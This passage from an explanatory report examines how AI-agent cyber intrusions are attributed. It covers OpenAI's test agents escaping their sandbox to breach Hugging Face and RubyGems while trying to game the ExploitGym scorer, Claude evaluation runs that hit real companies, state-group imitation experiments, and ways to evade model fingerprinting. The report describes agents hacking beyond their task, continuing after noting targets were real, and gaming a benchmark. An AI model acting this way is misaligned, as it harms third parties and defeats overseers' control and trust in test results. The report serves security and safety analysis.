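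Provider records cannot establish how much damage the operator did. The electoral institute said it had found no breach, the state of Jalisco denied one, and SC Media reported that the tax authority also dismissed the claims. A model's statement that it had copied a database would be weak evidence against these denials.

The number of people involved is also unclear. Claims Journal describes one unknown hacker who wrote in Spanish, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to "a small group of individuals". Gambit did not name a group but did not think a foreign government was responsible. The operator asked Claude where else to find government employees' identities, which suggests that the operator chose at least some targets during the operation.

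Other investigators could check part of Gambit's work because Gambit published indicators. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* describes an exposed server belonging to a group that the company was already tracking as SHADOW-AETHER-040. The server held conversations about breaking into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December and 4 January. Trend Micro used Gambit's indicators to confirm that both companies were studying the same group. Nobody outside Anthropic and its partners could make that comparison for GTG-1002.

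Trend Micro then found a campaign against Brazilian financial organisations that used many of the same tools and methods. It left open the possibility that the two campaigns were related but tracked them separately, mainly because the Mexican group used Spanish and the Brazilian campaign's scripts and programs contained Portuguese. The evidence for Spanish is stronger because it includes the operator's conversations with the agent. Trend Micro could not tell which model the Brazilian campaign used, so it had no obvious provider to ask.

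### Models with no provider to ask

Self-hosted models, like those BOSSAI's operator turned to, may leave no account record. SiliconANGLE reports that Google also saw suspected activity by UNC6508, a group allegedly linked to China, with intruders running openly available models inside victims' cloud systems. The cloud companies could still have records of the logins and computing used, but not necessarily of the prompts.

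An attacker can run a chat program on their own server while using models hosted by AI providers. Unit 42 found NextChat, a program that can connect to several companies' models, on a server used in attacks on Mexican organisations between April and June 2026. It concluded that the attackers were using commercial models. In this setup, the providers receive the requests, but the attacker's server may hold a fuller history of what the operator asked each model. Unit 42 found that the attackers had left the interface open to the internet, so investigators could see prompts that would otherwise have been scattered across several companies' logs.

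## Intrusions that no operator intended

In all the intrusions described so far, someone seems to have intended the break-in. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, without being asked to. OpenAI was using the agents to test how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws, and they got out of the isolated test environment and onto the internet. OpenAI was both the operator and the AI provider and had records of what the agents did, but for about a week it did not know that they were responsible.

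### What Hugging Face inferred

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face reported that it had found and contained an intrusion earlier that week. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, had flagged the activity. Analysts then used AI agents to work through a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the whole campaign. It cited the thousands of actions, the many short-lived computing environments in which they ran, and a control channel that moved by itself between public services. It also said the system appeared to be "built on an agentic security-research harness", meaning a scaffold made for studying hacking, but did not explain why it thought so. It did not know which model was involved.

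Both inferences were broadly right. But Hugging Face considered only two kinds of model, a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely available one without restrictions. It did not mention that an AI company might be testing its own model with some safeguards switched off. That omission is understandable, since no company had yet disclosed such an accident.

### How the two investigations met

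OpenAI had seen several warning signs by then. The timeline combines Hugging Face's disclosure with the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | – | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | – | Responders trace suspicious network scanning to a hacking test and advise that the test can continue |
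| 5–7 July | – | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal server, take it offline, make repairs and resume testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into its production systems | Does not notice the break-in |
| 16 July | Publishes its account without knowing who was responsible | – |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI, one of its customers | Asks whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
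| 19 July | – | Receives an alert about a hacking test but sees no connection with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Tells OpenAI that it has already replaced two stolen credentials | Asks for help replacing the credentials and realises that its agents may be responsible |
| 21 July | – | Announces that its models were responsible |

After the repairs in early July, OpenAI thought it had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Some staff had seen the agents' message board, but the managers responsible for detecting incidents did not understand its significance. OpenAI later accepted that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

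The two companies made the connection almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, but Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. OpenAI described this exchange in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026) uses the talk to reconstruct the events. It dates OpenAI's first contact as a customer to 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report does.

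The matching credentials did not prove that both companies were investigating the same incident, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials already exposed on the internet, where another intruder could have found them too. OpenAI says only that the match made this "possible". Hugging Face then reported that the name of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account had also appeared in its investigation. All three would be very unlikely to match if the incidents were unrelated.

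However, an outsider who had broken into both companies could have left the same three matches. OpenAI could rule this out because it had records of the test runs, including the agents' reasoning. It also had little reason to admit to an attack it had not caused. It hired CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings, and let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work at OpenAI on events between 26 June and 13 July.

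### Could Hugging Face have worked it out alone?

The server name was the most direct clue in Hugging Face's own evidence. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found it, or whether the name made the owner obvious. Even if the owner was obvious, investigators would normally suspect that the intruder had broken into OpenAI too and was using its server as a relay, like Karen's computer in Lin's story. Hugging Face would still have had good reason to warn OpenAI, and that warning might have been enough to start a search of the right records. Identifying the machine could therefore have led to the operator even if investigators had misunderstood the operator's role.

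Another clue was that the agents downloaded private files belonging to CyberGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI models find security flaws. Most spies and extortionists would have little use for these files, but they might help an agent trying to pass a hacking test. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack*, an analysis of traces the agents left on public pages, describes a "completely single minded focus on CyberGym". It also notes that many of the agents' control scripts had "c2" (command and control) in their names, and that a real attacker would be unlikely to label them so plainly. It suggests that the agents may have treated the attack as a practice exercise.

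These observations were made after OpenAI's announcement, when it was easier to see what mattered. The paper also warns that its conclusions about motive are subjective. The clues point to a type of organisation rather than to OpenAI in particular. Anthropic, for example, has used CyberGym to test Claude.

Other evidence could have misled investigators. The agents launched part of the attack from an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Modal's chief technology officer confirmed the customer had been hacked. The application was labelled CyberGym, but an unknown third party had set it up. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that on 30 July Hugging Face corrected its account of the outside parties involved. The maintainers of ExploitGym,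 the benchmark OpenAI was running, had played no part in OpenAI's deployment.

Analysts could also have miscounted the attackers. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack* identifies two families of accounts that used somewhat different methods, but does not establish whether they belonged to separate agents or to different phases of one attack. According to OpenAI, agents built on two models took part. Analysts who grouped the activity by method might therefore have created two clusters for one operator.

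### Signs from May

In September an independent German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face users' accounts on 13 May. Wiedermann-Moeller noticed in logs that both accounts were sending files in unusual formats to Hugging Face's servers, according to Pixel Magazine's *Agentes da OpenAI sondaram a Hugging Face em maio, dizem investigadores* (2026). Researchers who reviewed the data thought the agents were looking for a way into the network but found no evidence that they had got in.

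OpenAI's August report had already described an agent's activity on that date, 13 May. The agent needed a missing protein database file for a training task, guessed that Hugging Face might have it, and searched for it using a user's access token that was already exposed online. Wiedermann-Moeller's finding suggested that the activity went further, because sending malformed files to a server looks more like testing its defences than searching for a file.

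Two outside experts supported the attribution. 李 reports in *OpenAI AI智能体5月就疑似“探测”Hugging Face* that Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne said the hijacked accounts and the probing matched the known behaviour of OpenAI's agents. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, agreed. Such a match is weak evidence on its own, since other intruders also hijack accounts and probe servers. OpenAI's response is stronger evidence. A spokesperson said the company had disclosed the events of 13 May and had privately told Hugging Face about the related activity that Wiedermann-Moeller found.

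凤凰网's *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026) reports that neither the researchers nor OpenAI found that the May probing was part of the July incident. OpenAI's agents were working on different tasks in the two episodes, and each set had its own reason to think Hugging Face might hold something useful. Although the episodes had the same operator, they were not necessarily one campaign. By contrast, when a human group probes a company in May and breaks into it in July, analysts may reasonably suspect a single plan.

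On 11 May, two days before the accounts were hijacked, someone uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. The maintainers suspended new registrations for four days. Researchers named the campaign GemStuffer but could not determine its purpose, because the packages seemed to collect information that was already public (Heaton, 2026, *AI agents attacked RubyGems, and nobody noticed for months*).

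Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents. They had only the published packages to work from and could not see the agents' reasoning. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sets out three grounds:

- Many packages had "oai" in their name, author field or email address.
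- The packages fetched similar files, using similar tricks, to agents that had been writing on disused wikis. OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own.
- A language model appeared to have written the code.

The third ground is almost no help in identifying the company responsible, and anyone can type "oai". Willison finds the resemblance to the wiki agents most convincing. A forger would have struggled to imitate those agents in May, because the researchers did not describe them publicly until September. Another company's agents might have used the same tricks for similar tasks, but they would have had no obvious reason to write "oai". The first two grounds are therefore much stronger together than either is alone.

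The motive also made more sense once researchers considered that the intruder might be an agent with a research task. A comment in one package described the package as a "malicious crawler" for documents from Southwark, in London. An agent told to find these public documents might attack a code library if it could not reach them in the usual way, whereas a criminal would have little reason to.

OpenAI was still investigating the attribution on 15 September, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). People familiar with the matter said OpenAI's staff had not realised their agents were involved until Nightingale found the activity (凤凰网).

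### Anthropic starts from its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether its own agents had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. When Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July, the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

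Investigators usually start with a victim and look for an operator. Anthropic started with transcripts that showed which model had acted, in which run and on what instructions, so it had only to establish whose systems Claude had entered. This makes the attribution very strong. However, the list of incidents may be incomplete, because a company can find only what it recorded and thought to look for.

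In each test, Anthropic had told Claude to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other.

Claude reached its victims largely by chance. One victim's web domain matched the name of the fictional company in the test. In another run, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, believing it was part of the simulation. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package. One was a security company's malware scanner, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the third incident, after failing to reach its intended target, Claude scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one.

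A victim who knew none of this could easily have misread the evidence. The security company might have concluded that someone had targeted its scanner, even though Claude did not know the company existed. An analyst who compared the three victims to find out what the operator wanted would have been looking for a pattern that probably didn't exist.

The models also responded differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued, and in two of its four runs it did so because it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. An intruder that leaves for no obvious reason may therefore be an agent that realised its mistake, but a human may also leave early, for example after finding nothing of value.

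### Motive without a sponsor

OpenAI's agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The agents looked for other ways to get a good score and guessed that Hugging Face might have solutions. METR and Redwood's investigators thought the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the automated scorer worked (SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*).

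Hugging Face could see the theft of private data and credentials but not the agents' reasoning. That evidence would have fitted espionage or the first stage of an extortion attempt. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later asked OpenAI to release the agents' records (Ticong, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*).

Those records also indicated that the agents understood more than early coverage had suggested. In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have thought of their actions as cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face investigator who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A month later, Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that the agents had often recognised that hacking real companies was not part of their assignment, but that most continued anyway.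 One reasoned that it should go on because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", but kept using its stolen access.

OpenAI's staff did not intend the intrusion, but the agents chose to break into Hugging Face, and some did so after noting that it was outside their task. Simply calling the intrusion unintentional is therefore misleading. When attributing it, investigators need to separate the agents' intent from the staff's, because the agents' reasoning explains why they attacked Hugging Face but is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted them to.

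To establish who was ultimately responsible for an intrusion, investigators usually trace it from the person at the keyboard to whoever gave the orders, but here nobody gave such orders. Asking who benefited does not help either, because OpenAI got unreliable test results and had to rebuild some of its own systems after the agents attacked those too. Von Arx made a similar judgement about the wiki agents. According to tbreak, he told Reuters that it seemed "extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted them to do this".

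Investigators also can't rely on the operator to know what happened. If Hugging Face had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether it was behind the attack, OpenAI would probably have said no, and would have believed it. A sincere denial from an AI company is therefore weak evidence unless the company has searched its records. The RubyGems case suggests even a company already investigating its agents can miss an incident.

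A company or state that ordered an intrusion could later claim that a test had gone wrong. To check such a claim, investigators would need the agents' instructions and reasoning, as well as evidence of what happened to the stolen data. The operator would hold most of this. In the Hugging Face case, outsiders saw some of these records, but OpenAI chose whom to invite and asked them to look at a limited period. Fifteen state attorneys general have since asked OpenAI to preserve its evidence.

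The victim's immediate response need not depend on any of this. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of Sophos describes the incidents more as failures of containment than as stories about attackers, and argues that familiar security measures still decide the outcome. Hugging Face had closed the flaws, removed the agents' access and replaced the stolen credentials before it knew whose agents they were. But replacing the credentials did not stop the agents at OpenAI, which were still attacking OpenAI's own systems on 19 July and which only OpenAI could shut down.

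## Experiments on imitation of known groups and on automated attribution

Investigators of real intrusions rarely learn for certain whether they named the right operator, so the accuracy of their methods is hard to measure. In an experiment, researchers set up the attack and therefore know the answer. Experiments have tested whether AI agents can pass for known state groups, whether AI models can identify the group behind an attack, and whether software can identify the model an agent runs on.

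### One model playing five groups

The claim that AI makes false flags easy for anyone comes from an experiment that Balassone and colleagues published in June 2026. They had one model, Claude Opus 4.6, imitate five groups from the MITRE catalogue. APT28 and APT44 (also called Sandworm) belong to Russian military intelligence, and APT29 belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service. APT41 is a Chinese group that both spies and steals for profit, and Lazarus is North Korean.

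For each of the five groups, the researchers wrote several pages of instructions based on its catalogue entry, describing the group's aims, style and usual techniques, with example commands. Everything else was the same. The agent started from the same kind of machine with the same tools, and was instructed in a short message to spread through the network and take over its computers.

The agents attacked two practice networks. One imitated a technology company and had about 20 machines. The other, which the researchers call the military network, imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency and had about 15 machines, with strong barriers between its parts. An AI defender had 30 minutes to prepare before each attack, which then lasted about five and a half hours. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model. The researchers ran each combination of the five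 groups, two networks and two defenders once, for a total of 20 runs.

The outcome depended far more on the network than on which group the agent was playing. On the company network, the attackers won all ten runs, taking over between 2 and 12 machines. The agent playing Lazarus once took control of the whole network in 84 minutes without the defender noticing. On the military network, all ten runs ended in a successful defence or a draw, even though some agents guessed passwords tens of thousands of times.

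This split slightly simplifies the results. Under the researchers' rule, an attacker won if it gained control of the network's central accounts or at least three machines, and lost if it took no more than one machine. Two runs fell between these thresholds, with two machines taken. The researchers scored the run on the company network as a win for the attacker. They scored the run on the military network as a marginal defence because the attacker broke through only after the defender's session had ended.

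### How well the agents matched their groups

Balassone and colleagues then listed the techniques the agents had used on the company network and checked how many appear in the assigned group's catalogue entry, including techniques linked to the group through its software.

| Group played | Techniques seen | Found in the group's entry | Machines taken from Opus 4.6 / alias2-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
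| APT28 | 45 | 32 (71%) | 6 / 12 |
| APT29 | 41 | 33 (80%) | 3 / 6 |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 (64%) | 4 / 11 |
| APT44 | 42 | 25 (60%) | 2 / 10 |
| Lazarus | 38 | 21 (55%) | 8 / 10 |

They conclude from these figures that the imitations were good enough "to be plausibly mistaken for the real groups". They also report that all five began the same way, by scanning for weaknesses, looking for running services and guessing passwords. In eight of the ten company runs, the agents took over Velociraptor, a tool the defenders used to monitor and manage their machines, and sent their own commands through it, although no group's instructions mentioned this.

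The researchers say that differences between the groups appeared only later in the attacks. They give three examples: the agent playing APT28 logged in with stolen password hashes instead of passwords, the one playing APT29 got the central server to send its password data, and the one playing APT41 altered the login system to capture passwords. But the paper's tables show that none of these behaviours was unique to one group. The agents used stolen hashes when playing all five groups, the agent playing APT44 also got the central server to send its password data, and the one playing APT28 also altered the login system. An analyst who relied on these three behaviours could easily have named the wrong group.

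### Would anyone have been fooled?

The experiment in *Synthetic APTs: the Collapse of TTP-Based Attribution* did not test attribution. The defenders only had to detect and stop the attacker, and the researchers did not give analysts unlabelled logs and ask which group was responsible. The paper's statement that a defender could not have told the groups apart is therefore a prediction based on how similar the runs looked.

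The match rates cannot settle the question either, because the researchers compared each run only with the group it was meant to imitate. To interpret a 71% match with APT28, an analyst would also need to know how well the same techniques match other groups. The paper's appendix allows a rough check. About 24 of the 32 techniques that matched APT28 are also listed for APT29, so the agent imitating APT28 matched APT29 at a rate of at least 53% (24 of 45). The agent imitating Lazarus matched Lazarus at a rate of 55%, which is only slightly higher.

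In that example, an analyst who picked the better match would still have chosen APT28, the group the agent was imitating. This is some evidence that an agent could mislead a crude comparison with the catalogue. But APT28 and APT29 are only two of the more than 140 groups in the catalogue, and a group with a long entry will match almost any intrusion fairly well. Differences in entry length may also partly explain why APT29 scored 80% and Lazarus 55%.

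Two other comparisons are missing. The first is with an agent that was not told to imitate any group. If that agent had matched APT28's entry at 60%, the pages of instructions would have added little. The second is with the groups' real intrusions. Without knowing how closely a genuine APT28 intrusion matches the entry, readers can't judge whether 71% is a convincing imitation.

The measure also favors the imitator because it ignores any of the group's techniques that the agent didn't use. An agent that only scanned the network could score 100%. Balassone and colleagues also measured how much of each group's repertoire the agents had used, counting only techniques possible on these networks, and found between 4% and 34%. They acknowledge that the runs bore little resemblance to the assigned groups and argue that this too defeats attribution, "not because the emulation is too good, but because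 it is too generic". But an intrusion that looks generic would not usually lead an analyst to blame a particular state. It would leave the attacker unidentified, which is a problem for investigators but not a successful false flag.

### An open-book test

The researchers wrote the instructions from the same catalogue entries they used for scoring, so a high score partly shows that the model could follow a description it had just been given. Since the catalogue is public, this is a fair test of what a forger could do. It is less useful for judging whether an analyst would be deceived, because analysts also compare evidence they have never published.

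Much of that other evidence was absent from the experiment. No agent got in through a phishing email, although the one playing APT29 tried on the military network. None used custom malware, disguised its communications with its own servers or covered its tracks. The agents did not rent servers, register domains or choose their victims. They also all had the same mission, whereas a real group's aim is often one of the best clues to its identity. The agent playing APT44, a group known for destroying data, wiped nothing, even though its instructions mentioned Olympic Destroyer. At most, the experiment tests attribution based on techniques alone, which careful analysts avoid.

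The similarity between the runs also has simpler explanations than a general tendency of AI agents to behave alike. One model, in one scaffold, attacked the same two networks with the same tools. Most intruders who know nothing about a network begin by scanning it, and Velociraptor was protected by passwords set before the exercise began. Human teams might have started the same way. To show that AI makes attackers more alike, researchers would need to compare several models and several human teams on the same networks.

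Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that using one attacker model and one scaffold limits their findings. They mention early tests with a second, independently developed scaffold, in which the agents again produced recognisable behaviour for APT28 and APT29, with match rates in the same range. Two of the paper's authors developed that scaffold, so outsiders have yet to repeat the result.

### Record-keeping and commercial interest

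The scoring involved some judgement. The researchers asked the same model to list the techniques it found in the logs, and a person then checked its report against them. The paper does not describe hiding from either the model or the person which group the agent was imitating, so doubtful cases could have been scored in favour of the expected answer.

The paper also contains errors. According to the text, the agents used between 3 and 17 techniques in each run on the military network, but the results table gives 21 for one run and 24 for another. The difference matters because the researchers argue that agents show their assigned character only when they get deep into a network. One successful attack on the company network used only 16 techniques, so some failed attacks used more techniques than some successful ones. The text also gives three runs in which the defender never noticed the attacker,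 while the table shows four. None of this changes the main match rates, but it is a reason for someone else to recount them.

Seven of the eleven authors work for Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that makes both the scaffold and the alias2-mini defender. Another works for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the practice networks. The paper declares no competing interests. Alias Robotics sells AI attackers and defenders, so it benefits from a finding that AI attackers can act like state hackers. The paper also describes alias2-mini flatteringly, calling its strategic results equal to those of Opus 4.6, although on the company network alias2-mini lost an average of 9.8 machines per run and Opus 4.6 lost 4.6. The commercial interest does not make the results wrong, and the paper includes enough detail for others to find these problems.

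The paper's conclusion is more cautious than its title. It suggests that attribution based on techniques "may require revision" and acknowledges that the agents did not reproduce the full behaviour of any group. The results support that weaker claim, especially for attacks that fail early. Researchers could test the title's stronger claim directly and fairly simply by mixing unlabelled logs from real intrusions, imitations and agents with no assigned group, then counting how often analysts named the right one.

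### Asking a model who did it

Rani and Shukla (2025), in *AURA*, describe a system of several AI agents that names the group behind an attack and explains its choice. They collected 2,229 published reports on attacks by state and other advanced groups, put 2,199 in a searchable library, and kept 30 for testing. The 30 test reports were all published after the models' training data ended.

For each test report, one model first reduced the text to a structured list of techniques, malware, tools, indicators of compromise and dates. The system searched the library for similar passages, and an agent decided whether they were relevant. A final model then named the two most likely groups and countries and wrote a justification. Rani and Shukla tried four models for this last step and switched off web searches so that the system could not look up the answer.

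GPT-4o was the best at identifying groups. Its first choice was right in 19 of the 30 cases (63%), and one of its two choices was right in 22 (73%). Its first choice of country was right in 26 cases (87%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the right group first in 16 cases, and its two choices of country always included the right one. Both models' group scores are far better than random guessing among the more than 150 known groups.

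These scores are also easier to achieve than they look. Rani and Shukla gave the system three attempts at each case and counted the case as correct if any attempt was right. Under this rule, a system that was right only 30% of the time would score 66% if its attempts were independent. GPT-4o's attempts were probably not independent, so its rate per attempt is likely to be higher than 30%, but the paper does not report it. When the rule also allowed two choices per attempt, the system could name up to six countries, while an investigator may have to name only one. The extra guesses help because a handful of countries account for most of the known state groups.

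A simple search would be a fairer comparison than random guessing, because the test data still included the names of malware. In the example that Rani and Shukla discuss at length, the list included Crimson RAT, a program closely associated with the Pakistani group APT36, and web addresses that imitated Indian government sites. AURA correctly chose APT36, but an analyst could probably have done the same by typing "Crimson RAT" into a search engine. The researchers did not report how well a keyword search of the library, or a human analyst, would have done. They also did not remove the malware names to see how much the techniques alone contributed, which is what matters most when an agent writes new tools for each victim.

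The test measured agreement with companies' published attributions, which may sometimes be wrong. The companies also chose which evidence to include in their reports, usually after reaching a conclusion. In a new intrusion, no one has yet separated the relevant evidence from thousands of irrelevant log entries. The sample was also small, so a score of 19 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 78%.

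Given a report on APT28, AURA ranked APT29 first, and given one on Lazarus, it ranked Kimsuky, another North Korean group, first. Rani and Shukla present these errors as a strength because the right group came second and the country was correct. That may be good enough for a company preparing its defences. But APT28 and APT29 belong to different Russian intelligence services, so a government that relied on AURA's first choice to sanction the responsible officers would name the wrong people.

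The system wrongly chose APT29, but its explanation was fluent and cited real techniques and targets. Rani and Shukla assessed the explanations with automatic measures, such as readability and variety of vocabulary, and by asking GPT-4o to rate them. GPT-4o's ratings averaged 8.87 out of 10 for fluency and 8.6 for informativeness. None of these measures shows whether the reasons support the conclusion. An analyst could trust a well-written explanation more than it deserves.

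### Inconsistent and overconfident?

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) reached a much more negative conclusion from easier tasks. It tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 reports about campaigns by 86 groups between 2008 and 2020. In the main task, the models had to extract from a report the group's name, the start of the campaign, the vulnerabilities used and how the attackers got in.

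This task tests reading rather than attribution, since the report usually names the group. Even so, the models got the group right only 87% to 89% of the time. A report on one group often mentions others that have used similar methods, and the models sometimes picked the wrong name. Earlier studies found similar or better accuracy on various extraction tasks, but their passages were about 20 to 100 words long, while these reports averaged 3,009 words. Showing the models worked examples lowered their accuracy on group names to between 82% and 84%, and further training on similar reports lowered it to between 68% and 80%.

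In another task, the models received a group's name and description and had to supply other facts from memory. They gave the right country in 70% to 78% of cases. Gemini and Mistral scored 2% on the type of attacker, such as criminal or nation-state. This is so much worse than guessing that the scoring method may partly explain it. For example, the dataset has separate labels for state actors and spies, and many groups are both.

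The evidence that the models were inconsistent is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Mezzi and colleagues gave each model the same inputs ten times, with settings meant to keep the answers the same. The ranges they calculated for the models' overall scores were at most 2 percentage points wide when the models extracted facts from reports and 6 points when they answered from memory. But small changes in the overall score can hide larger changes in individual answers, which would matter to an analyst working on one case.

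They also tested whether GPT-4o's confidence matched its accuracy, but could not test the other two models because the probabilities behind their answers were unavailable. The average gap between GPT-4o's confidence and how often it was right was 19 percentage points for a group's country, rising to 38 when the model was given worked examples. For the type of attacker it was 45 points. These are large errors, but the measure does not show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident. An analyst should not treat a model's 90% as the "high confidence" of a threat intelligence report, which depends on the quality of the sources.

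Both studies used models from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how well current models would do. Newer results can depend heavily on the test setup. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) checked eight cybersecurity benchmarks, including tests of attacker attribution, with ten models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A single change in how a test was run or scored could move a model's result by more than 80 percentage points. Two benchmarks with similar tasks ranked the same models quite differently, largely because only one gave partial credit and because they treated aliases differently. A model that answers "Cozy Bear" when the key says APT29, another name for the same group, may be marked right or wrong depending on the scoring rule.

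The answer keys contain mistakes as well. Berriche and colleagues looked at questions on which most models disagreed with the official answer. An automated check of 998 of these found the official answer wrong in 238. Companies often revise their attributions, so a model could be marked wrong for giving the current one if the answer key is old.

### Naming the model instead of the group

Researchers have had more success in identifying which model produced something. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), a study of C programs, distinguishes this task from identifying a human author, telling human code from machine code, and recognising code that a person and a model wrote together. Attack scripts may well fall into the last category. Models differ in how they structure programs and name things. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) cites earlier work in which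 a classifier chose the right model out of five more than 95% of the time.

An agent's actions can also reveal its model. In *Known By Their Actions* (2026), websites recorded what visiting agents did on the page. Using only these records, software distinguished 14 models with an F1 score of up to 96%, a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications. Two ways of disguising the agents' behaviour worked at first but failed once the software had trained on disguised examples. Pasquini and colleagues describe a similar method for intrusions, Trace, which examines the commands an agent runs on a decoy server. Trace identified the correct model family in 98% of sessions, but they tested it on only seven models, each from a different family, in a single hacking exercise.

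These scores come from choosing among models the software already knows. *AgentTrace* (2026), which identifies a model from how it uses tools, chooses its answer from a fixed list of candidates. If an intruder used a model that was not on the list, such a method would name the wrong one. *AgentTrace* also requires the investigator to give the agent test tasks, which a victim normally cannot do.

The overall accuracy of 90% or more that Pasquini and colleagues achieved with their decoys for intruders, described earlier, depends mainly on agents giving away their own names. Using only the agents' writing, the researchers identified the right model out of 15 in 45% of runs with one decoy and 54% with another, compared with about 7% for random guessing. For one of these decoys, accuracy fell to 36% when the agent had a kind of task that was new to the software. The writing is therefore a useful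 clue but often not enough to name a model.

The software breaks an agent's text into sequences of two to five characters, gives more weight to the unusual ones, and compares the result with an average for each known model. Researchers need only a few samples of a new model's writing to add it. Across all the decoys, the software recognised Grok 4.6 from its writing in 81% of runs but GLM-5.3 in only 21%.

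An operator can try to prevent attribution by telling an agent to give a false name. When Pasquini and colleagues gave six models this instruction, the agents complied in 92% of runs, and accuracy based on declared names fell from 95% to 8%. From the agents' writing, the software still picked the right model out of all 15 in 77% of these runs. The researchers then had the software ignore any declared name for which it had no writing samples, which raised overall accuracy to 79%. But all the false names in this test belonged to models without samples, and the rule would not stop an operator who chose the name of a well-known model that had them.

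Operators could also imitate another model's style. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) discusses GhostPrint, a study which showed that a company can train a weaker model to reproduce a stronger model's fingerprint. The study concerned companies that secretly sell customers a cheaper model than advertised, but an attacker could use the same idea. Changes that aren't meant to deceive also cause attribution errors. According to the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a model's recognisable behaviour can shift with its standing instructions, safety rules and developer updates.

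### What the model's name is worth

In the experiment by Balassone and colleagues, correctly identifying the model would not have helped distinguish the five imitated groups, because the model was Claude Opus 4.6 all 20 times. In real cases, unrelated criminals and spies can also use the same model, so a popular model is as weak a clue to the operator as any other widely shared tool.

The use of different models is also weak evidence that two intrusions had different operators. The person who broke into Mexican government systems used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and BOSSAI's operator switched from commercial to self-hosted models. An analyst who started a new activity cluster whenever the model changed would have counted each of these operators as two.

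A model's country of origin also does not indicate the operator's. Pasquini and colleagues mention a campaign in which the attacker used the Chinese model DeepSeek with a scaffold called Hermes Agent. Unit 42 learned this from session logs and configuration files that the attacker had left exposed, and it described the attacker as Chinese-speaking. The choice of DeepSeek would have been poor evidence for that by itself, because anyone can download the model.

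The name of the model is more useful for helping investigators decide where to look next. If only its developer and a few cloud companies offer the model, they know whom to ask for account records, but there may be no such records if anyone can download it. A model that an operator has trained further for private use would be a better clue to identity. If its style were distinctive and appeared in several intrusions, analysts could suspect a common source, as they would with rare malware code, as long as nobody had sold or stolen a copy of the model.

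## Experiments on tracing an agent to an account

Even when investigators identify the model behind an intrusion, any of its customers could be the operator. Chocron and colleagues have designed and tested a way to narrow the search to one account. They define "agent attribution" as determining who deployed an agent, starting from something it did, and believe they are the first to define this as a separate security problem. Their method finds only an account, so investigators would still have to establish who was using it and on whose behalf.

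### The missing match

A victim can tell an AI provider roughly when an agent acted and which commands it ran. The provider cannot identify the session from these details alone, because millions of sessions may have been open and many other customers' agents would have been copying files for ordinary reasons.

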